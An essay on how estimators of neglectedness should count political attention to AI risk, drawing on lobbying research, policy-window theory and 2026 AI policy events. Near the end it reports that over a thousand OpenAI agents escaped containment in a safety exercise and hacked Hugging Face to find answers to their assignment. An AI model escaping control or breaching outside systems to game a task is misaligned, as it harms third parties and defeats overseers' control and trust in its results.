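Ownership can't fully explain the difference between attention and money, because estimators count other foundations' money, which a donor doesn't own either. The formula for neglectedness gives the value of one more unit. A donor can supply one more dollar like those already in the total, but not one more hour of a committee chair's time. A donor can pay people to ask for that time, and lobbyists do compete for it, but the chair decides how to use it. Political attention also affects lobbying. *Congressional and Presidential Effects on the Demand for Lobbying* (Baumgartner, Larsen-Price and colleagues, 2011) showed that congressional interest in an issue, measured by hearings, helps to determine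 how many lobbyists work on it, and has a larger effect than government spending.

A committee chair with twenty hearing days has to allocate those days among topics, so it makes sense to ask how many AI has already had. Members may learn a great deal from the first hearing on loss of control and very little from the tenth. The case for treating attention as an input is sound for the people who control it, but much weaker for a philanthropist choosing between grants.

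Scarce attention can also limit what a field achieves without being part of its resources. Suppose a committee will give AI four hearings a year, and ten groups have proposals that each need one. Funding an eleventh group produces no more hearings. If the committee doubles its hearings to eight, the number of groups that miss out falls from seven to three, so money spent on preparing proposals goes further. But an estimator who counted the four new hearings as resources would record the field as more crowded and rate the next grant as less valuable.

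Treating attention as ordinary labour avoids the problem of setting a price for it, but gives an oddly small figure. If the 40 members of Congress who have discussed loss of control or AGI each gave the subject 5 percent of their working time, their time would equal that of two full-time workers, or $200,000 a year at 80,000 Hours' rate. That would add little to a field of a few thousand people. Members' time matters because they can vote and call hearings, and a count of their hours does not measure that power.

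### Staff time, agenda time and salience

Official staff time is the easiest part of political attention to count. It has a budget line, managers can assign it, and salaries buy it. A government unit with 50 people testing AI models would add 50 to a headcount, or $5 million at 80,000 Hours' rate, if the estimate did not already include them. The count would miss some work, such as that of a civil servant who spends one day a week on AI. Zhu distinguishes the policymakers' agenda (what individual politicians attend to) from the policy agenda (where resources go), which budgets measure best.

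Budgets can outlast the attention that created them. Jones and Baumgartner found that federal spending on crime and justice kept rising through the 1990s, although crime was falling and the press and Congress had lost interest. By then, agencies and programmes existed, and professional groups could argue that lower crime showed the spending was working. Staff time is thus useful for estimating neglectedness because it is a good guide to how many people are working on a problem, even if it is a poor guide to how much politicians care about it today.

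Agenda time is harder to measure. Researchers can count hearings, and Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) examined nearly 22,000 of them from 1971 to 2010. But *Evaluating Congress’s information processing capacity*, published by LegBranch, reports that hearings on health, public lands and social welfare came to have fewer witnesses, and that fewer of the exploratory ones included several viewpoints, while hearings on the environment and international affairs changed little. Two issues with the same number of hearings may therefore have received quite different amounts of useful scrutiny.

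Salience is the hardest to count because it has no natural unit and no price. Speeches record what politicians choose to say, and polls measure the public's concerns rather than politicians' concerns. Even Gallup's long-running question about the most important problem has limitations. Jones and Baumgartner note that its wording has changed, that it shows only how many people put an issue first, and that Gallup asked it once in 1954 and not at all in 1953 or 1955.

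Public concern does not translate into agenda time at a steady rate. For the economy, Jones and Baumgartner found that Congress held more hearings when the public was worried, and that economic conditions had no separate effect once they controlled for that worry. Adding public concern to hearing time would therefore count much of the same thing twice. For crime, however, hearings peaked in the 1980s, when the fewest people named it as the country's most important problem.

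## How money and staff obtain political attention

If a committee chair gives time to an advocate paid by a funder, that attention results from money and labour that the resource total already includes.

### From a grant to a bill

Suppose a foundation gives $300,000 to an advocacy group, which hires three people for a year. They hold 60 meetings with congressional staff and persuade ten staffers that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. One works for a committee chair, who then holds a hearing. A member who attends the hearing introduces a bill. Someone estimating neglectedness could record something at every step, but few of these things would be new resources.

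| Link | What an estimator might record | What is new at this link |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Advocates | 3 full-time staff | Nothing, because the grant pays them |
| Meetings | 60 meetings | The officials' working time |
| Belief | 10 persuaded officials | Nothing |
| Hearing | 1 hearing | The time of committee members and staff |
| Bill | 1 bill | Drafting by public employees |

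If the money reaches the group through an intermediary fund, it may also appear in two budgets before the group hires anyone.

The same difficulty arises in national accounts with intermediate goods, which firms use up in making other goods. A farmer sells wheat to a miller for $100, the miller sells flour to a baker for $150, and the baker sells bread for $250. These sales add up to $500, but the economy has produced only $250 worth of bread. Statisticians therefore count either the final product alone or the value that each business adds to what it bought. The farmer adds $100, the miller $50 and the baker $100, which also makes $250.

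The same method works for the grant. If the meetings, the hearing and the drafting took 360 hours of public employees' time, that time cost about $18,000 at 80,000 Hours' rate of $100,000 per worker per year. Adding the $300,000 grant brings the total to $318,000. An estimator who added together the grant, the three salaries it paid and the foundation's spending to get the hearing would count the same $300,000 three times and arrive at $900,000.

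*Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study of foreign lobbying, describes access to officials as having little intrinsic value to interest groups. They seek it because it lets them influence later and more important steps, starting with the drafting of bills and their revision in committee.

The comparison with making bread from flour is weaker for the hearing. A baker can't make bread without flour, but the committee might have held the hearing even if no advocate had contacted it. The hearing also has no market price, as bread does. Whether it belongs in the chain depends on whether the advocates helped cause it. Political scientists have modelled and tested how money and labour affect what legislators do.

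### Lobbying as a subsidy

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) proposed that lobbyists mainly give free help to legislators who already agree with them. The help may be policy analysis, information about what other politicians plan to do, or labour such as writing a speech. This would explain why lobbyists spend most of their effort on allies, which makes little sense if their aim is to buy votes or change minds.

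Their model assumes that legislators have to work to influence policy, that they are short of time, staff and information, and that they care about several issues, some more than others. It also assumes that lobbyists specialise in a few issues and so can do work on them more efficiently than a legislator's office can. In the model, a legislator divides a fixed capacity between the lobbyist's issue and everything else, so more progress on one normally means less on the other. The lobbyist increases that capacity without changing the legislator's preferences.

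Suppose a legislator's office has 100 hours a month and always gives 20 percent of its available capacity to AI. A lobbyist hands over finished work on AI that would have taken the office 10 hours. Capacity is now 110 hours, of which AI gets 22 and other issues get 88. Work on AI has risen by only 2 hours, because the office moved 8 hours of its own time to other issues. If a stronger ally who gives AI 60 percent received the same help, work on AI would rise from 60 hours to 66. The lobbyist gains three times as much by helping the stronger ally, which explains why lobbyists would focus on legislators who already support their cause.

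Hall and Deardorff call this a simple grant and think a matching grant is more realistic, since lobbyists usually have to work with an office. For example, a lobbyist suggests an amendment, and the legislator tells an aide to drop other work and develop it. If the lobbyist adds an hour for every hour the office spends, the first legislator's 20 hours produce 40 hours' worth of progress on AI. A legislator who is more willing to trade one issue for another would also move some of the office's time from other issues to AI.

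These examples complicate the idea that advocates buy attention, because more work on AI gets done without the first legislator spending more time on it. That legislator's time on AI falls from 20 hours to 12 under the simple grant, and stays at 20 under the matching grant while progress doubles. A donor who judged the lobbyist by the legislator's hours on AI would conclude that the money did harm in the first case and had no effect in the second. Speeches would be a poor measure too, because an estimate would count a speech written by a lobbyist twice, once through the lobbyist's salary and again through the parliamentary record.

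The model also predicts that legislators will welcome like-minded public interest groups that have no money for campaigns, and that lobbyists will favour productive allies such as committee leaders. Lobbyists should try to change minds only when a legislator has weak views, a public vote is likely and the result is in doubt. Hall and Deardorff think these conditions rarely occur together. If they are right, a legislator who receives a lot of help on AI probably cared about it already, and the correlation between lobbying and attention overstates the effect of lobbying.

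### Paying for a hearing from a busy policymaker

*Competing for Attention* (Cotton 2016) models a policymaker who faces more proposals than there is time to study or carry out. Interest groups offer political contributions. The policymaker reviews the proposals of the groups that gave the most, learns how good those proposals are, and then decides which to adopt. A contribution buys only a review, so a bad proposal can still fail.

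Cotton finds that giving attention to the highest contributors generally leads to the best possible policy and can also bring in the most money. This is because a group with a strong proposal has more to gain from a review than a group whose proposal would not survive one, so it will pay more. The argument requires that groups with better proposals be willing to pay more, which is doubtful for AI because a technology company can outbid a small charity whatever the quality of their proposals.

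The two models differ on whether money can increase the total amount of attention. A legislator in Hall and Deardorff's model can do more in total because lobbyists share the work. Cotton's policymaker has a fixed amount of time, and contributions affect only who gets it. If an AI safety group wins a review in Cotton's model, some other group loses one, so total attention is unchanged. In both models, adding the attention to the money spent to obtain it would be double counting.

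### Experiments on access and persuasion

Donors may get more meetings because they give to politicians who agree with them, rather than because the money itself gets them access. To test this, Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, worked with CREDO Action, a liberal American organisation with about 3.5 million members. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action was seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. It asked 191 congressional offices to meet about a dozen local members who had given money to political campaigns. The offices were all of one party, and none was already cosponsoring the bill.

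The researchers grouped similar legislators in threes and randomly chose one from each group. That legislator's office received an email describing the visitors as local campaign donors. The other two offices received the same email, but it called them "local constituents". Neither version implied that the visitors had donated to the legislator being contacted. CREDO followed up only once.

Offices offered some kind of meeting 48 percent of the time when the attendees were described as donors and 43 percent when they were described as constituents, which was not a significant difference. But donors were much more likely to be offered a meeting with someone senior. Of the 64 offices told about donors, 8 provided the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 3 of the other 127. Including the next rank of senior staff, the figures were 12 of 64 (18.8 percent) and 7 of 127 (5.5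 percent). For members of Congress alone, the gap was 7.8 percent against 2.4 percent, which fell short of conventional significance (p = 0.07).

This is strong evidence that a reputation for giving money gets senior attention, though the counts are small and the exact ratios are uncertain. The experiment doesn't show how much money it takes to get a meeting, because the researchers varied what the offices knew, not how much anyone donated. Offices may also have taken the label as a sign that the group cared more about the bill. The experiment also can't show whether access changed policy. Nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions across the two experimental groups, and Kalla and Broockman say this is too few to reveal much.

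Donors may have no such advantage with more routine requests. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez tested whether municipalities in five American states complied better with freedom-of-information requests from donors, and found no evidence of greater access. But the law requires officials to answer these requests, whereas a chief of staff can choose whom to meet.

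A meeting may also fail to persuade. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with three real lobbyists in two state legislatures. The lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators policy information about bills or budget items that were already well advanced. In the first experiment, a citizen advocate who was a disabled veteran briefed legislators in person about bills to help veterans. In the others, lobbyists for colleges and universities sent written material and asked for supportive posts on Twitter.

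| Experiment | Legislators | Measure of support | Without lobbying | With lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2016) | 81 | Cosponsoring veterans' bills | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| 2 (2016) | 210 | Tweeting for education funding | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| 3 (2017) | 206 | Tweeting for education funding | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| 4 (2018) | 196 | Tweeting for student aid | 0.0% | 0.0% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. In the second and third experiments, the comparison group also received an email asking for a tweet, so they tested only the effect of adding a page of research. The advocate in the first experiment got the attention of most of the legislators assigned to him, meeting 22 of 24, but this did not make them significantly more likely to cosponsor.

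In the first experiment, a legislative staffer also gave the same briefings to other legislators, who supported 26.7 percent of the bills they heard about. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust staff more than lobbyists. But the staffer happened to present two popular bills disproportionately often, and adjusting for this shrinks the effect from 10 percentage points to 4, with a standard error of 3.1. This estimate is too imprecise to show that the staffer persuaded anyone. The advocate's adjusted effect was −1.2 points with a standard error of 2.1, so a benefit of up to about 3 points remains possible.

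Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbying may matter more at an earlier stage, when legislators are setting the agenda or drafting a bill. Their experiments could not test this because the bills had already been written. Together with the congressional experiment, their results indicate that money can improve access without access producing support, so a donor who pays for meetings may not get hearings or bills as a result.

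### From news stories to politicians

Advocates can also try to reach politicians through the public. *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White 2017) measured the first step, the effect of news stories on public discussion. The researchers recruited 48 mostly small news outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiments. In each experiment, two to five outlets agreed to write about the same subject within one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and randomly chose one of them for the stories to run.

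Across 35 such experiments, the stories increased Twitter discussion of the broad policy area by an estimated 19.4 percent on the first day. Over the week, the extra posts came to 62.7 percent of an ordinary day's volume, or 13,166 posts. The effect had disappeared by about the sixth day. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the view in the articles.

That is a large response to about three extra articles, although King and colleagues favoured quiet weeks, when a story has less competition. An advocacy group that helped place such stories would get several days of public discussion and would need more stories to sustain it. The researchers did not measure whether any official noticed.

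Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, examined the later part of this route, from public to congressional attention, for AI. The study used 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles, all from 2017 to 2019. In weeks when public tweeting was one standard deviation higher, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets about AI, 22.4 percent above their weekly average. A one-standard-deviation rise in congressional tweeting was associated with only 2.4 percent more public tweeting. A second method, which allowed for delays and included the newspaper articles, also indicated that the public led Congress. Public attention explained 9 to 10 percent of the variation in congressional attention.

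Public tweets about AI and economic innovation predicted 20.2 percent more congressional messages on the same theme. Tweets about ethics, a category that included bias, transparency and safety, predicted a rise of 13.1 percent that was not statistically significant (p = 0.149). Tweets about competition with other countries had almost no relationship with congressional messages on that theme. Catastrophic risk is closest to the ethics category, so the results give little support for the idea that public worry about catastrophic risk would have reached Congress in those years.

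Schiff warns that the results don't prove causation, because an outside event could prompt both the public and politicians to post. People who use the hashtag #AI are also an unusual sample of the public, and the data end three years before ChatGPT. Schiff cites an earlier study of 100 policy topics in which the general public did not lead Congress, so AI may have been an exception, or the people using the hashtag may have resembled the AI industry more than the general public.

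### Advocacy on catastrophic risk from AI

Lobbying research mostly concerns issues that politicians already understand, but advocates for AI safety often have to explain the issue first. Segerie (2026), in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, divides a policymaker's progress into four levels. At Level 0, the policymaker knows that serious people think there is a big problem. At Level 1, they are convinced of the risk. At Level 2, they actively push for safety, and at Level 3, they do so even if they have to make sacrifices or act without allies.

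Segerie, who runs the advocacy think tank CeSIA, estimates from personal experience that at least a third of the policymakers met in international forums have not reached Level 0. The 40 members of Congress who have discussed loss of control or AGI are mostly at Level 0 or 1, and about three politicians are at Level 3. These are rough judgements by one person, but the scale is useful because a count of speeches would not distinguish someone at Level 0 from someone at Level 3. Hall and Deardorff's subsidy works only for legislators who already want to act, roughly those at Level 2 or above. Below that, an advocate has to persuade the legislator, which is uncommon in their model.

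Segerie thinks persuasion takes repeated contact. In one study cited in the essay, ten-minute conversations on voters' doorsteps changed attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and a minister's chief of staff with twenty other priorities may be harder to persuade. Segerie therefore asks funders to stop treating a second group as redundant when it carries the same message. This matters for neglectedness because, if an official acts only after hearing from several independent groups, the third meeting may achieve more than the first, and returns to advocacy would rise before they fell. However, the null results in the state legislatures are a reason for caution, since lobbying the same legislators in two successive years did no better than lobbying them once.

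The campaign group ControlAI works in a similar way. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) describes how the group first gets people's attention, with advertisements for the public and cold emails for politicians, and then gives them information. By February 2026 it had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 had supported its campaign on superintelligence, extinction risk and binding regulation. Lawmakers who answer a cold email about extinction may be unusually open to the subject, so these numbers do not measure how many changed their minds.

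ControlAI had one person in Canada, Samuel Buteau. According to Segerie, he assembled a cross-party group of members of Parliament who publicly signed the campaign's statement, and this led to a series of parliamentary hearings on the risk from superintelligence. If that account is right, this is a clear case in AI policy of attention as an outcome, because roughly one worker's time produced attention that an estimator might value at many times his salary.

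However, the account comes from a sympathetic advocate, and nobody can observe what the Canadian Parliament would have done without the campaign. News coverage of AI may also have drawn Canadian politicians' attention. A fairer test would compare several parliaments that ControlAI approached with similar ones that it did not.

Other groups spend much more to obtain attention for different ends. Segerie reports that Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior European Commission officials in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry (including 10 with Google), 12 with civil society and 1 with academics. The European Union was negotiating the final terms of its AI Act that year, so much of the attention probably concerned what the law would require of companies.

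Counting all 97 meetings as attention to AI risk would make the problem look far less neglected than it was. Even the 12 meetings with civil society may have had little to do with catastrophe. Segerie searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found the word "superintelligence" in 15 and "cyber" in 518. A reader who looked for the idea instead of the exact words found concerns about loss of control in about 7 percent. Segerie accepted this but maintained that fewer than 1 percent discussed existential risk explicitly.

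### Attention that no advocate paid for

Some of the attention that AI now receives came from sources other than advocates. Segerie concedes that Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed governments, and the company's subsequent meeting with the White House may have raised political awareness of cyber risk more than all civil society organisations combined. Anthropic spent a great deal on the model, but it did so to build a product, so it would be unreasonable to count that spending as a resource devoted to making politicians worry about AI.

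The attention that followed was also narrow. In Segerie's meetings with ministerial staff, Mythos helped draw attention to cyber risk, but most officials did not look beyond that risk, and some asked whether the claims were hype. A release can bring a minister to Level 0 without any advocacy but leave them unconvinced that anyone could lose control of an AI system.

Double counting is not a reason to exclude attention that came from an accident or a product launch. Suppose advocates caused 40 percent of the hearings on AI risk and events caused the rest. Adding all the hearings to the total would count the advocates' work twice, once as money and staff and again as hearings. Excluding all the hearings would avoid this, but excluding the 60 percent caused by events would need a separate justification, such as that no donor can direct events or that hearings do not substitute for money.

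In practice nobody knows the percentages. In *Charbel-Raphaël's Shortform*, a thread of brief posts, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reported that France had brought loss of control before the UN Security Council as a matter of international peace and security, for the first time. A reader offered congratulations, guessing that CeSIA had contributed. It may have, but so may French diplomats, other groups and the news. Segerie quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says credit is hard to assign partly because officials are persuaded by several groups that independently give them similar evidence. If each group was necessary, each could claim the whole result, and the claims would add up to more than what was achieved.

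Professional evaluators of advocacy usually separate a group's activities, such as briefings and meetings, from interim outcomes, such as greater awareness, new champions in a legislature or a place on the agenda. Both come before a change in policy and the effect of that change on people's lives. Political attention counts for them as an interim outcome. Because many other people and groups also influence it, evaluators often ask whether a group plausibly contributed, without trying to calculate its exact share.

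Segerie's proposal to judge governance work by "minds moved" follows the same approach. It would at least reward more than the number of meetings held, but a changed mind may not change a vote. Evaluators also classify attention from the standpoint of the grant they are reviewing. A hearing that last year's grant helped to produce is an outcome of that grant. But a donor deciding what to fund this year finds the committee already interested, and has to ask how that interest affects the value of the next dollar.

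## Policy windows and attention as an enabling condition

A committee's interest makes advocates' earlier work more useful if they already have a bill for the committee to vote on. If they don't, the interest may fade before they finish writing one. The political scientist John Kingdon set out a theory of this kind of timing in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a 1984 book about the US federal government. He drew on 247 interviews from 1976 to 1979, according to SuperSummary's study guide of the same title. Mucciaroni, in *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, traces the theory to a 1972 account of how universities make decisions. In that account, problems, solutions and people circulate separately, and decisions depend on which of them happen to meet.

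### Problems, proposals and politics

Kingdon describes three largely independent streams of activity. The problem stream contains conditions that people have come to see as needing government action. Officials notice these conditions through indicators such as crime rates, through complaints about existing programmes, and through focusing events, which are sudden and visible.

The policy stream consists of ideas that specialists in agencies, universities, think tanks and congressional offices propose, criticize and combine, often for years. The ideas that survive tend to be technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to the politicians whose support they need. The political stream consists of the public mood, pressure from organized interests, and changes in who holds office.

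A policy window opens when a change in the problem stream or the political stream gives advocates a chance to push a proposal. Some windows open on schedule, as when a law comes up for renewal or a new administration takes office. Others follow a disaster or a scandal. Somebody then has to join the streams, and Kingdon calls these people policy entrepreneurs. They put time, reputation and sometimes money into a proposal they hope to see adopted. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes Kingdon's description of how they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand".

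In one of Kingdon's examples, supporters of urban mass transit first presented it as a cure for traffic. When interest in traffic declined, they presented much the same proposal as a cure for pollution, and later as a way to save energy.

Windows close for several reasons. Officials may feel they have dealt with the problem, or they may have tried and failed, and be unwilling to spend more time on it. The event behind the window may drop out of the news, or a sympathetic official may leave. Sometimes nobody has a workable proposal. The textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* quotes Kingdon as saying that people who miss a window must "bide their time" until the next one.

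Political attention belongs mainly to the problem and political streams. It rises when an event alarms officials or when an election brings in people who care about an issue. The policy stream depends on paid staff. A group that employs three people for two years to draft and test a bill spends $600,000 at 80,000 Hours' rate, perhaps before any legislator has shown interest.

Accounts of the theory differ on how many of the three streams must join. Mucciaroni treats a problem, a solution and a political opportunity as all necessary. Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process*, a guide for advocacy evaluators, requires only two of the three. Part of the difference may come from how success is defined. Kingdon distinguishes the subjects officials are paying attention to from the shorter list they are about to decide on, and he thinks a subject is much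 more likely to reach the shorter list when all three streams join.

### Adding and multiplying

Two formulas express the difference between attention as an input and attention as an enabling condition:

- input: output = ln(R + wA)
- enabling condition: output = A · ln(R)

R is the money already devoted to the problem, A is the amount of attention, and output is progress in arbitrary units. In the first formula, w is the dollar value of one unit of attention. The logarithm represents diminishing returns.

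In the first formula, the value of the next dollar is 1 / (R + wA). If a field has R = $100 million and its attention is worth another $100 million, tripling that attention raises the effective total from $200 million to $400 million, so the next dollar is worth half as much as before.

In the second formula, the value of the next dollar is A / R. If A rises from 1 to 3 while R stays at $100 million, that value triples.

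The table shows how much an extra $1 million adds to output. It includes the Cobb-Douglas function from the earlier discussion of money and talent, with attention in place of talent. The rows use different units, so values can be compared only within a row.

| How attention enters | Output | Before attention triples | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to money | ln(R + wA) | 0.0050 | 0.0025 | Halves |
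| Multiplies resources | ln(√(R · A)) | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | None |
| Multiplies results | A · ln(R) | 0.0100 | 0.0299 | Triples |

A donor who knows only that political attention has tripled cannot tell whether the value of the next dollar has halved or tripled. Attention and funding are substitutes if more attention lowers the value of the next dollar, and complements if it raises that value. A busy hearing schedule is a sign of crowding in the first case and of opportunity in the second.

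The middle row, where the value of the next dollar stays the same, shows why it may not be enough for attention and money to be complements in the ordinary sense. Attention raises the value of the next dollar only if it improves the results of the opportunities themselves, for example by tripling every prepared bill's chance of passing.

The third formula also fits the view that each stream is necessary, because output is zero when A is zero, however much money the field has. That is plausible for legislation but wrong for technical research on AI, which does not depend on legislators, so a donor would need to apply the formula only to governance work.

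Donors tend to spend more on issues that get more attention, which can reverse the result. If attention triples and other donors respond by quadrupling their spending to $400 million, A / R falls from 1/100 to 3/400. The next dollar then achieves a quarter less than before the surge, even though attention multiplies results.

None of the three formulas includes time. A surge in attention today adds a great deal to the value of work that advocates can finish quickly, such as briefing a committee on an existing bill. But a bill that takes two years to draft depends on the level of attention two years from now. If A has fallen back to 1 by then, today's surge adds nothing to the value of starting the draft.

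### Criminal justice reform as a bet on a window

The funder now called Coefficient Giving held that attention can multiply results. Karnofsky's *Potential U.S. Policy Focus Areas* grouped possible causes by the criterion on which each stood out. The tractability group, headed "Windows of opportunity", covered areas that seemed unusually ripe for change over the next several years, with criminal justice reform first.

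People on the left had long argued that the United States imprisoned too many people. Now incarceration was at a historic high while crime was falling, states were short of money, and some conservatives had begun to favour shorter sentences. Coefficient Giving's *Criminal Justice Reform* (2014) noted that more than two dozen states had passed reform packages since 2007.

The funder also found proposals that were ready but underfunded. For example, a programme in Hawaii gave people on probation random drug tests and immediately sent those who failed to jail for a few days, instead of sending them to prison after repeated violations. In Kingdon's terms, prison numbers and state budgets were the problem, programmes like Hawaii's were the proposals, and conservative interest was the politics. The funder guessed that reform could cut prison populations by about 10 percent in the near term without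 making the public less safe.

Karnofsky (2014), in *Our Writeup on Criminal Justice Reform*, acknowledged that some other causes had higher stakes and that some were more neglected by philanthropists, but these causes generally lacked the same policy window. He was thus willing to give up some neglectedness for better timing.

Karnofsky treated only some surges of attention as openings. Public opinion on same-sex marriage was also shifting fast, but advisers said that campaign was "in the endgame" and that another large funder would add little. Edward Snowden's leaks had drawn more attention to surveillance, but Karnofsky expected that field to be crowded already or to become so. These judgements are consistent with A / R, since a cause with plenty of attention can still offer little to a new donor if it also has plenty of money. He also warned against giving much weight to whatever was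 in the news or before Congress, because the organisation meant to commit to a cause for years.

Nuño Sempere, in *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* (2022), counts almost $200 million in Open Philanthropy grants for criminal justice reform from 2013 to 2021. In 2021 Open Philanthropy moved this work to a new organisation, Just Impact, with $50 million in initial funding, and explained that global health and development offered better value.

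The programme officer, Chloe Cockburn, had defended the grants in 2020 partly because of their timing. Open Philanthropy estimated that they were about a quarter as cost-effective as the best charities GiveWell recommended, but she thought they were worth more than that. She argued that treating children for intestinal worms would still be important in ten years, whereas the chance to change the justice system was limited to a particular moment.

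Nuño Sempere thinks the money would probably have done more good elsewhere. His main model assumes that a campaign to cut the prison population by 25 to 75 percent would cost $2 billion to $20 billion and have a 1 to 10 percent chance of success. After a correction that readers suggested, the expected cost was about $8,160 for each additional year of healthy life, compared with his figure of $245 for the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets.

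On these figures, the policy window could not have made the grants as cost-effective as bed nets. If good timing had tripled the chance of success, the cost would have fallen to about $2,700, still eleven times that of bed nets. To match bed nets, the chance of success would have had to be 33 times the model's average of about 4 percent, which is more than 100 percent.

The inputs are guesses, and several readers disputed them. One, who had received funding from Open Philanthropy, thought a reasonable forecast in 2014 would have assumed a quarter of the cost and five times the chance of success, because the moment looked favourable. Those figures would make the campaign 20 times as cost-effective, at roughly $400 per healthy year, between bed nets and the $690 the critique gives for cash transfers to poor households. The verdict on the grants therefore depends heavily on how open the policy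 window was.

Another reader recalled wide optimism in 2014 about a bipartisan deal in Congress, helped by the conservative Koch network. The grants looked like a bet that a small push would be enough. This reader called the bet a miscalculation because Congress passed only a limited bill, and not until the end of 2018. The reader added, however, that states and cities had made a lot of progress. A third reader noted that many grants went to strongly left-wing groups. If such groups were unlikely to help a bipartisan compromise, much of the money did little to take advantage of the policy window that had justified it.

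Open Philanthropy replied that it disagreed with several points in the critique. It had wound the programme down gradually so that future grantees and staff would trust it not to leave suddenly. The formulas omit this cost. A donor who enters a field because attention is high may have to keep funding it at a lower rate of return after the attention has gone.

None of this shows what the grants achieved. One reader cited a 20 percent fall in the US incarceration rate between 2008 and 2019, but the fall began before the grants did, and nobody in the discussion could say how much of it Open Philanthropy had caused. The case is better evidence of how a funder reasoned than of whether attention multiplied its results.

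### Attention without matching proposals in AI policy

Kingdon's theory implies that attention achieves little when the policy stream contains no suitable solutions. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, found signs of this in early US policy on AI. The study covered 63 documents, published between 2016 and 2020, that the federal government had listed as key to its AI strategy. Schiff read about 2,300 pages and labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions, events and themes they mentioned.

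Ethics received almost as much attention as innovation when measured by the number of documents that discussed it, 57 of the 63 compared with 59. But innovation was the leading theme in 40 documents and ethics in only 12. Four kinds of solution made up 53 percent of all those proposed: cooperation, mostly between government and industry; research and wider use of AI; access to data; and workforce training. Ethical concerns often appeared in introductions and mission statements but faded from the detailed recommendations.

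The documents cited an even narrower range of events. Nearly 96 percent of these events belonged to a class that Schiff calls traditional, which includes technical advances, military developments and the adoption of AI by industry. Scandals and protests made up the rest. Well-known warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appeared.

Schiff suggests two explanations from Kingdon's list of what lets a proposal survive. Some ethical goals lacked a technically feasible solution. The standards agency NIST, for instance, reported broad agreement that AI standards should reflect ethical considerations but said it was unclear how. Other goals, such as reducing inequality, may have gone further than policymakers would accept. In the third formula's terms, A was fairly high, but little of R had gone into proposals that an agency could adopt.

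The study is limited evidence about catastrophic risk. Schiff did not give that risk its own category, labelled the text alone, and covered mainly the executive branch, so the findings leave out congressional hearings. The general pattern is still relevant to a donor who measures attention by counting mentions. Almost every document mentioned ethics, so a count of documents would have suggested a much wider policy window than the recommendations did.

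### Mythos and the direction of a focusing event

Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed governments in 2026, was a focusing event in a loose sense. Stricter definitions require the event to cause harm, but officials reacted mainly to what the model could do.

Kingdon thought such events seldom move a subject up the agenda by themselves and usually strengthen a concern officials already have. Governments had agencies, budgets and laws for dealing with hackers long before Mythos, which may explain why most officials in the ministerial meetings described earlier considered only cyber risk. According to the same account, the US executive order that followed almost failed and did not address loss of control, and a declaration by G7 ministers covered cyber risk but also omitted loss of control.

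This evidence comes largely from one advocate's experience, and nobody appears to have surveyed officials before and after the release. If it is right, a single figure for attention to AI would mislead a donor. For example, if attention to cyber risk tripled and attention to loss of control did not change, then under the third formula the next dollar spent on cyber policy would achieve three times as much, but the next dollar spent on loss-of-control policy would achieve the same as before.

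Advocates might still have used the interest in hacking to start discussing AI systems that nobody can control, much as supporters of mass transit shifted their argument from traffic to pollution. The think tank behind those ministerial meetings tried this, and its head later judged that it had been too slow. It needed to have the analysis and relationships in place before the model came out.

### The Sanders–Casar bill and the three streams

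Another event in 2026 related more directly to loss of control. Axios reported that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. Senator Bernie Sanders referred to the attack on 3 September when he announced legislation to ban superintelligence, and he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September.

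*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a bill that would permanently prohibit any AI system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The bill would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying such systems. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

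One supporter argued online that the bill arrived when all three of Kingdon's streams had converged. The claim is strongest for the problem stream, because Sanders could point to the Hugging Face attack as a vivid example and leaders of AI companies were themselves warning of catastrophe.

The policy stream is less clear. Sanders's bill is a written proposal with definitions, an agency and penalties, but few members of Congress can have had time to get used to the idea of banning superintelligence. In Kingdon's account, that often takes years. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, and the full text of the bill was not yet public when he announced it.

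The claim is weakest for the political stream. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported calls from industry and government for a pause on the most advanced development, and some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. But both sponsors were leading progressives in a Republican-controlled Congress. Cappelletti gave the bill "long odds", noting that lawmakers had struggled to agree even on milder rules and that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight.

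No ban on superintelligence had become law by early December 2026. Ten weeks is too short to judge most bills, but this one will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. So far its record fits the view that two streams can put a subject on the agenda, but a decision needs all three.

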